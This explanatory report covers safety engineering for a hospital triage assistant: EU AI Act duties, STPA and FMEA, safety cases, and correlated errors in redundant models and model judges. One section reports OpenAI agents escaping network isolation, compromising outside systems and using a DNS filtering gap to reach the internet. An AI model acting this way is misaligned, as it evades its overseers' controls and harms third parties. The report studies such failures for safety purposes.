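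Article 15 contains the Act's main provisions on robustness. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. The provider must achieve robustness and may do so through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, which explains the law without adding duties, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An assistant that withheld its score when the oxygen reading was twenty minutes old would fit that description.

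Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which "possibly biased outputs" end up "influencing input for future operations". Suppose the assistant keeps learning from hospital records. Patients it ranks high get more tests, the tests find more illness, and the records then seem to confirm the ranking. Patients it wrongly ranks low get fewer tests, so fewer of those mistakes are discovered. The rule applies to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. It is less clear whether it covers a fixed model that the provider replaces once a year with one trained on the same skewed records.

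The remaining duties concern the provider as an organisation. Article 17 requires a documented quality management system that covers design procedures, changes to the product, risk management, incident reporting, resources (including security of supply) and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The provider can scale the system to the size of its organisation but must still achieve the required level of protection. If the provider buys its model from another company, the amended Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will give. Breaching that duty can now lead to a fine.

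Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. Much of this data has to come from deployers, such as hospitals, because only they know what later happened to a patient.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. The provider must generally report an incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone died. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so for them the Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a triage assistant that is a medical device contributed to a death, the main report would therefore go through the medical-device system. Neither Article 73 nor the hospital's matching duty would apply if a nurse spotted the wrong ranking in time, because the definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

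### What it requires of the hospital

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the assistant and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the purpose. When it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. It must tell patients that it uses such a system, and tell staff before introducing it.

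If the hospital has reason to think that the assistant may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the hospital must suspend its use. Article 26 does not expressly require a tested manual procedure to replace it. A hospital without one would have to choose between breaking the law and running the department without any triage. Other rules, such as EU cybersecurity law for health care, may require continuity plans, and a provider could include one in its instructions.

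The hospital can also become the provider under Article 25 if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, to triage. It would then have to meet all the requirements in the previous section, from the risk file to the quality management system. The original supplier would have to share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system. A sentence to that effect in the supplier's terms could leave the hospital with all the provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them.

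### Dates and missing standards

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament voted in June to delay them, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026). Regulation 2026/1744 moved the requirements for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It sets no separate date for a system in both groups, so the provider of a triage assistant that is also a medical device would be wise to prepare for December 2027.

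Systems already on the market stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. If the provider sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies without new duties. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption gives a provider a reason to leave a serious weakness in its assistant unfixed, because a redesign may make the full Act apply.

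More changes are due before the rules apply. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that it can apply instead of parts of the Act. This could affect medical devices, among other products. By 2 September 2027 the Commission must also publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale, which leaves providers of Annex III systems three months to use them.

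The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". Without such a standard, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, each provider has to work out its own way to prove compliance, and each assessor has to judge that proof from scratch.

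The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. EN 18286, which covers quality management and so mainly Article 17, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards, including those on robustness, were still in development at that point.

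EN 18286 has changed rather little for robustness so far, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the announcement by the standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, says that the standard "changes everything". A provider can follow an agreed method for organising its work, but it still has to work out for itself how to show that the assistant copes with a broken feed. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not fill this gap, because that standard is not harmonised.

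The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly provided more time. This is largely right for the core duties, since Articles 9, 14 and 15 still require what they did before. Someone who thinks those duties are sound would see that as a strength of the amendments. But the new rules on suppliers, and the power to let product law replace parts of the Act, could make a practical difference to a hospital.

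### The three frameworks applied to the triage assistant

The table shows the main evidence that each framework calls for. The EU Act specifies who must supply it. Under the other two frameworks, each organisation is responsible for its own part of the evidence and has to obtain the rest by contract.

| Level | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Test results and documented limits, usually from the provider | Test records from whoever develops the model | Provider: tests against thresholds set in advance, and accuracy figures in the instructions |
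| System | Evidence that the assistant can fail safely in its actual setting | Risk and impact assessments, monitoring plans and event logs | Provider: risk file, override and stop functions, robustness measures. Hospital: suitable input data |
| Organisation | Risk tolerance, named roles and plans for supplier failure | Policy, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action | Provider: quality management, monitoring and incident reports. Hospital: trained overseers, logs and suspension when necessary |

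In the case of the frozen oxygen reading, the provider should, under the EU Act, have built a system that copes with faults in its surroundings, and the hospital should have supplied relevant data, which an old reading arguably is not. Each could blame the other, because the Act requires the provider to have a written agreement with its suppliers but not with the hospital. The two would still need to settle in their contract who checks the age of a reading.

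The frameworks cover the overlooked alert less well. Article 14 addresses the risk that people trust a system too much, but this nurse had no time to look at the alert. The closest provision requires the hospital to give overseers the "necessary support", but the Act does not define how much is enough. ISO/IEC 42001 would require the hospital to provide adequate resources and investigate the lapse, but the hospital would again decide what is adequate.

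NIST's voluntary framework addresses the outage most directly. It calls for contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI or data from third parties, which is the hospital's situation. The EU Act focuses on the provider, through robustness and security of supply. A provider with two data centres might comply and still go offline.

### No common failure rate

None of the three frameworks states how often a triage assistant may be wrong. NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation set its own objectives, and the EU Act requires the provider to choose suitable thresholds. The Act does set numbers for some other requirements, such as keeping logs for six months and having two people confirm certain biometric identifications.

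Bisconti and Galisai defend leaving numerical limits out of general standards. A share of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so no single figure could suit both. They propose adding profiles, a second layer of standards that would use the general test methods and set limits for particular uses. A profile for a triage assistant, for example, could set a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent patients that the assistant flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of other patients that it leaves unflagged). These minimums would apply to stated ranges of prevalence (the proportion of patients who are urgent).

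The proportion of alerts that are correct depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who are urgent. Suppose the assistant has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are urgent, it flags 95 urgent patients and 90 others, so about half its alerts are correct. In a department where only 20 in 1,000 are urgent, it flags 19 urgent patients and 98 others, so about five in six alerts are false. The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both departments, but nurses in the second have much more reason to ignore it.

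Until such profiles exist, two assistants could both comply with the Act even if one misses 5% of urgent patients and the other misses 1%. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy, which should help buyers, but they can choose different metrics, and the Act only requires the Commission to encourage common ways of measuring. Even a well-chosen accuracy figure would not cover the hospital's monitor feed or its nurses.

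## Finding hazards in the whole system before deployment

The EU AI Act requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks but does not prescribe a method. If a hospital asked its staff what might go wrong with a triage assistant, they would probably name failures they had already seen or read about, such as an outage or a wrong score, and miss others. Engineers have more systematic methods, which they can apply before a system is built, when changes are still easy to make.

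### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how accidents could arise from interactions between working parts, as well as from broken parts. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked as its makers intended, but the ferries' motion triggered it in parked rental cars, which then blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

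STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is the information it currently has about the state of the process. Thomas (2024) shows that the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its computer's process model wrongly indicated that it had already landed. Analysts using STPA start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to mistakes like this one that could cause them.

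The analysts begin by naming losses and hazards. For the triage assistant, the main loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm while waiting. Dobbe quotes Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. VTT, a Finnish research institute, limits the term to states that designers can eliminate or control, so a heart attack is not a hazard, because the hospital's designers cannot prevent it. One hazard here is that a waiting patient needs a doctor at once and nobody who could act knows it. The analysts then turn this hazard into a constraint, for example that someone able to act must learn within five minutes that a waiting patient has become urgent.

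Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls whom and what information comes back. A simple version for the emergency department has four controllers.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Sets staffing, switches the assistant on or off | Incident reports, waiting times |
| Provider | Changes the model and software | Whatever the hospital reports |
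| Nurse | Calls patients in, changes their order, takes measurements | The screen, the patients themselves |
| Assistant | Orders the list, raises alerts | The nurse's entries, monitor readings |

The drawing can reveal problems before anyone analyses it further. In this version, the assistant receives no confirmation that a nurse has seen an alert, and the provider does not find out what happened to a patient unless the hospital has agreed to tell it.

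In the third step, the analysts ask when each control action would be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four possibilities, shown here for the alert that tells staff to fetch a doctor.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No alert appears although a patient's oxygen is falling |
| Given when harmful | An alert for a stable patient draws away the only free doctor while someone else is in danger |
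| Given at the wrong time | The alert appears 15 minutes after the patient became urgent |
| Held too long or stopped too soon | The alert disappears before anyone has gone to the patient |

The same four questions apply to the nurse, the provider and the managers. For instance, the managers might switch the assistant off during a busy shift, before the nurses have a paper list ready.

### From unsafe actions to requirements

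In the fourth step, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about. One cause of the missing alert is the frozen monitor feed, which leaves the assistant's process model out of date. The analysts then look at the other controllers and ask why the nurse did not step in. If the screen shows 97% without the time of the reading, a busy nurse has little reason to get up and check.

An alert can also fail to appear even when every device works. Suppose the department has 12 monitors and 30 people waiting, so nurses attach the monitors to the patients at the top of the list. A patient near the bottom is measured only once, on arrival. If she gets worse, the assistant receives no new readings, so her score stays low, and the low score keeps her from getting a monitor.

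An alert can stop too soon because the designers made alerts disappear when anyone opens the patient's record, assuming that whoever opened it would act. If a receptionist opens the record to correct an address, the alert disappears even though nobody has acted on it.

These three scenarios lead to three design requirements:

1. Every reading carries the time of measurement, and the assistant withholds its score when a reading it depends on is too old.
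2. Staff measure every waiting patient again at fixed intervals, whatever the patient's rank, and the screen lists those who are overdue.
3. An alert stays on until a named nurse or doctor accepts the patient, and goes to the senior doctor if nobody has done so within three minutes.

The hospital's test on past cases would not have produced any of them. The test gives the model a stored set of measurements for each patient and compares its score with the outcome. It involves no screen or receptionist, and the model's ranking does not affect which patients the nurses measure next.

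Each requirement also changes the control structure, so the analysts have to repeat the analysis. If the third requirement sends the senior doctor twenty alerts an hour, it only moves the overload to that doctor. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA at the concept stage and refining it along with the design, partly to avoid the cost of correcting such flaws late.

The fourth step is the hardest to do well. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for it because beginners may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps in a set of scenarios. STPA ensures that analysts consider every control action on the diagram, but they may still overlook the receptionist.

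### Starting from component failures instead

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older and more widely known method. Analysts list the components, note how each could fail, and trace the effect of each failure on the rest of the system. In a common version, they also rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. A provider outage, which everyone would notice at once, might score 6 × 5 × 1 = 30. A frozen oxygen reading might score 9 × 2 × 8 = 144, so the hospital would deal with it first.

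The ranking is useful but less exact than it looks. A severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4, and raising the frequency of the frozen reading from 2 to 3 lifts its score to 216. Estimates of failure rates can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

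Analysts doing a careful FMEA would probably find the frozen reading, because getting stuck at the last value is a well-known way for a sensor feed to fail. They would be much less likely to find the patient who never gets a monitor, since they would have no failed component to start from. They could list "nurse fails to measure patient" as a failure, but that would suggest retraining nurses who were sensibly following the assistant's ranking.

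Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA, their own method, found every scenario that the traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some of these evaluations, they report, the analysts were not told that the system they were studying had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. But Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates, and their handbook refers readers to presentations at their own workshops for details.

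*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) found the two methods more evenly matched when applied to a collision avoidance system for cars. STPA found more hazards from software errors and slightly more from interactions between components, while FMEA found more from component failures. This is roughly what one would expect from how the methods work, and it contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything FMEA does. A hospital could reasonably use STPA for the department as a whole and FMEA for the monitor feed and the servers.

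### What the methods have found in AI systems

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to image generators at three stages: preparing the data, combining the model with other models, and use. They found technical, social and ethical problems by examining how models, users and development teams affected one another, even though they had little information about the model. This is encouraging for a hospital, which can rarely inspect its provider's model.

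In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to other researchers' published sketch of how a developer might keep an untrusted AI agent under control. He derived a list of unsafe control actions, worked out causes for some of them, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

Dobbe uses the method's concepts to explain a past disaster. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and a risk classification system played a part. In Dobbe's analysis, the system used illegitimate inputs, contained no information about what an accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards against error. He argues that an analysis covering the effects on families would have led to constraints such as a proper right to contest the decision. He may be right, but it is far easier to model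 the system correctly when the outcome is known.

These studies show that the methods identify plausible hazards, but none followed a deployed AI system to see whether the hazards occurred or whether removing them prevented harm. A longer list may also include many hazards that would never have mattered, and people have to spend time on each one.

Better evidence would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare. Suppose an emergency department makes five serious triage errors a year and a better hazard analysis would halve that number. The department would need about nine years of records from before the change and nine from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Twenty such departments pooling their records would need about six months on each side, if they all counted errors the same way. Until someone runs such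 a study, the case for STPA rests mainly on its logic and on the accidents it can explain. That seems enough to justify a few weeks of a hospital's work, but not to treat a finished analysis as proof of safety.

### Safety cases

Once the hospital has identified the hazards, it has to decide whether it has dealt with them well enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision as a set of claims, the evidence for them, and an argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

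The main claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for prioritising adult patients in this department when at least two triage nurses are on duty. Narrower claims support it, and most of them come from the hazard analysis. One is that no score relies on an out-of-date oxygen reading. To support this, the hospital's engineers disconnect the feed 200 times and record that the assistant withheld its score each time.

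Readers should examine the argument most closely. It might be that the software compares the time on each reading with the current time, and that the tests covered every way the feed can stop. This assumes that the monitors' clocks are right. If a monitor attaches a new time to an old value, the assistant will accept the reading even though it passed 200 tests. A good safety case includes such assumptions, so that people can check them now and know which claims no longer hold if one turns out to be false.

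### OpenAI's safety case and the lapse of September 2026

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In 2026 OpenAI began using them for training its most capable models, and one of the safety cases soon turned out to rest on a false assumption.

In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot.

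OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to its report, as quoted by IANS. The first assumption was false, but the second held. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Yet OpenAI did not stop the run until two and a half hours had passed. In STPA's terms, the command to stop came too late, and neither assumption covered that possibility.

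OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second such pause in three months. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

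OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. When employees use the model, it can access the internet, internal messages and source code. Its own behaviour then matters more, so OpenAI tests that behaviour beforehand. Public release involves further tests, some by outside parties.

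Some of the changes correspond closely to what went wrong in September. The company blocked internet access in two independent layers. If a model still gets through, the system now pauses the work automatically as well as alerting security staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output from frontier research models stops if the Control Room becomes unavailable. The automatic pause probably matters more than the 35-second stop, because the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order.

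The reviews appear to have had some effect. By OpenAI's own account, it held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. On the day OpenAI published the document, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, OpenAI's agents escaped testing environments.

### When the conclusion comes first

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe, because the project has a budget and a launch date. Kroll and colleagues describe a wider form of this problem, in which an organisation carries out risk management as an end in itself, without asking whether it reduces any risk. In one of their examples, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX-8 had already performed well on a military tanker. That may have been true, but the subsystem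 differed in important ways on the MAX-8, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

The best-known case is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, on 2 September 2006. It caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence's project team a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

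Haddon-Cave found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the work as complete when it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

A safety case of this kind can be worse than none, because managers who think someone has examined a danger stop looking for it. The hospital staff who write the assistant's safety case could make the same mistake if they treat a year without a known death as evidence that the assistant is safe, when nobody has checked what happened to the patients it ranked low.

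Haddon-Cave recommended calling the document a "risk case" and keeping it short, readable and proportionate to the danger. He also wanted the people who operate the system to write it, rather than outside consultants. These changes make it harder to hide an unresolved hazard in a long document, but they do not stop the people writing it from wanting a favourable answer.

Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety engineers contribute most when they try to show that a system is unsafe, since its designers are already trying to show the opposite. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein turn a similar idea into a procedure in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). For each claim, the people writing a safety case list reasons why it might be false, and confidence grows only as they rule those reasons out. In the triage example, "the monitor's clock may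 be wrong" would remain listed as an open doubt until somebody had tested it.

Someone independent also has to look for doubts the authors missed. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations protect and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from within.

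QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case is a warning that nominal independence achieves little. A challenger needs time, access to the raw evidence and enough standing to delay a launch. A hospital could give two experienced nurses from another department a week with the assistant and ask them to find a way that a patient with falling oxygen could go unnoticed. The safety case would then record what they tried, what they found and who decided to deploy the assistant despite their findings. The support for these remedies, like that for STPA, comes from case histories and argument, but a week of two nurses' time costs little, and they might well consider the receptionist's role.

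## Backup models and independent checks

A hazard analysis often finds a component whose failure nobody would notice in time or could make up for. The usual response is to add a second component. Redundancy means the second component does the same job as the first, and diversity means it does the job in a different way. A hospital that runs two copies of its triage model on two servers has redundancy without diversity. The second copy helps if one server breaks down, but when the model is wrong, both copies give the same wrong score.

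### Standby, voting and checking

In a standby arrangement, the second component takes over when the first one stops. The hospital might keep a contract with another provider and switch to its model during an outage. A standby doesn't help with wrong scores, because nobody switches until someone notices a problem. Staff also have to test the standby regularly, since it can break while idle.

In a voting arrangement, several components work on every case and the majority decides. This requires at least three components, because a disagreement between two shows that one is wrong but not which one.

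In a checking arrangement, one component examines or repeats another's work, and a disagreement triggers a safe response. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the flaps. If their outputs stayed too far apart for a set time, the system disconnected and the crew landed using backup procedures. Near Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red whenever two programs disagreed.

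When two scores for a patient differ, an emergency department could use the more urgent one until a nurse has looked at the patient, because it cannot pause care the way a railway can stop its trains. This would cause more false alarms but fewer missed emergencies.

### The common-cause limit

Suppose two models each sort patients into urgent and not urgent, and each gets 2% wrong. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong for 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of patients, or one in 2,500.

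Errors are rarely that independent. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once for one shared reason, such as a frozen oxygen reading that goes to both models. Engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from common causes and affects both components. If each fails at a rate p, common causes make both fail at a rate βp. Each component's remaining failures occur at a rate (1 − β)p, and these coincide only by chance. Adding the two gives

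P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 2% and β = 30%, the first term is 0.6% and the second is about 0.02%, so both models are wrong for about 0.62% of patients, or one in 160. This rate is about fifteen times what it would be if the models' errors were independent, but about a third of the error rate of a single model.

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the first term. Adding a third model with the same shared causes of failure would lower the risk only from 0.62% to 0.60%, whereas halving β by reducing what the hospital's two models have in common would lower it to 0.33%.

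### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers hoped that β would be close to zero for programs written by separate teams. They proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

The researchers had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

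Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults appeared at both universities. Students working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

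Voting still helped, reducing failures from about 700 cases in a million for an average program to about 40 for an average group of three. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, a group of three would have failed on only about one in a million if the failures had been independent.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They said it measured a "casual programming process" in a classroom, and a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

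In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because voting breaks down when programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. The UCLA study published no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether its programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

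Their best evidence came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it, and its results supported the same conclusion about independence. This seems to settle the narrow point, although these experiments also used students and fairly small programs.

Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, read the known experiments as confirming that diverse software is on average more reliable than a single version. The size of the improvement is hard to establish in advance. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently.

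*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents, which ran on models from several companies, produced 48 usable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. They used the circle through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them, which can be different.

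Running the programs in groups of three and taking the majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and two other programs can easily outvote it. The shared mistake was much harder to remove, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

### Correlated errors among language models

A hospital choosing a second triage model might expect one from another company to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation on more than 350 models. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

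| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages show how often two models that both got a question wrong would appear to confirm each other. They are not values of β, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong.

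Models agreed on errors more often if they came from the same company, shared a basic architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than a shared company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors became more similar as capability rose, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The two best models a hospital could buy may therefore be less independent of each other than two mediocre ones, though they would also make fewer errors.

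In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan question how to interpret such figures. Garg also worked on the 2025 study. Two models that pass easy questions and fail hard ones will fail together more often than you would expect from their accuracy, even if they have nothing else in common. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed less than expected. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' mistakes, so they could not tell a hard question from a blind spot that all the models share.

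When both models fail, the hospital needs to know why, because the cause determines the remedy. If a heart attack leaves no trace in the data that the models receive, a second model using the same data will miss it too, whoever built it, and only more information will help.

Other results from 2026 agree that models fail together, but differ on what predicts it:

- On Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%.
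- In forecasting, the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports.
- When 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, those from the same family were not clearly more alike in their errors than the rest, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found.

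Comparing models two at a time can also make a large group look safer than it is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs had implied 2.3%. Voting among these models, or choosing the best one for each problem, could therefore have been right at most 94.8% of the time. The exact rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but any group of models has such a ceiling, and a hospital can estimate its own from past cases with known outcomes.

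### When one model grades another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because human experts are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts any wrong answer that it would have given too. It also underrates better models because it marks down their correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. If the hospital used a second model to grade a year of triage scores, the scores could look more accurate than the patients' outcomes justify.

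Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost certainly be right if they all agreed. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often dispute, so results might be better on clearer tasks.

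Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest kind of check, in which two models judge the same claims and a false one gets through if both accept it. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two error rates of 2% and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the probability that both err is 0.63%. This is almost the same as the beta-factor result, because ρ and β have nearly the same effect when errors are rare.

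Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one version of the test, which read the models' internal states. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly. This is discouraging, but the models in the study made many errors, so much of the overlap was coincidence. If each model had an error rate of 2%, the same reduction in correlation would cut joint errors from 0.75% to 0.55%. It is not known whether using different families would achieve that reduction in triage.

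One of the better ways to use a checker is to look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues put each claim and its opposite to both models separately. A model that accepts both statements has made a mistake, which people can detect without knowing the right answer. The method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. The hospital could ask whether patient A is more urgent than patient B, and then whether B is more urgent than A, though a model that is consistently wrong would still pass.

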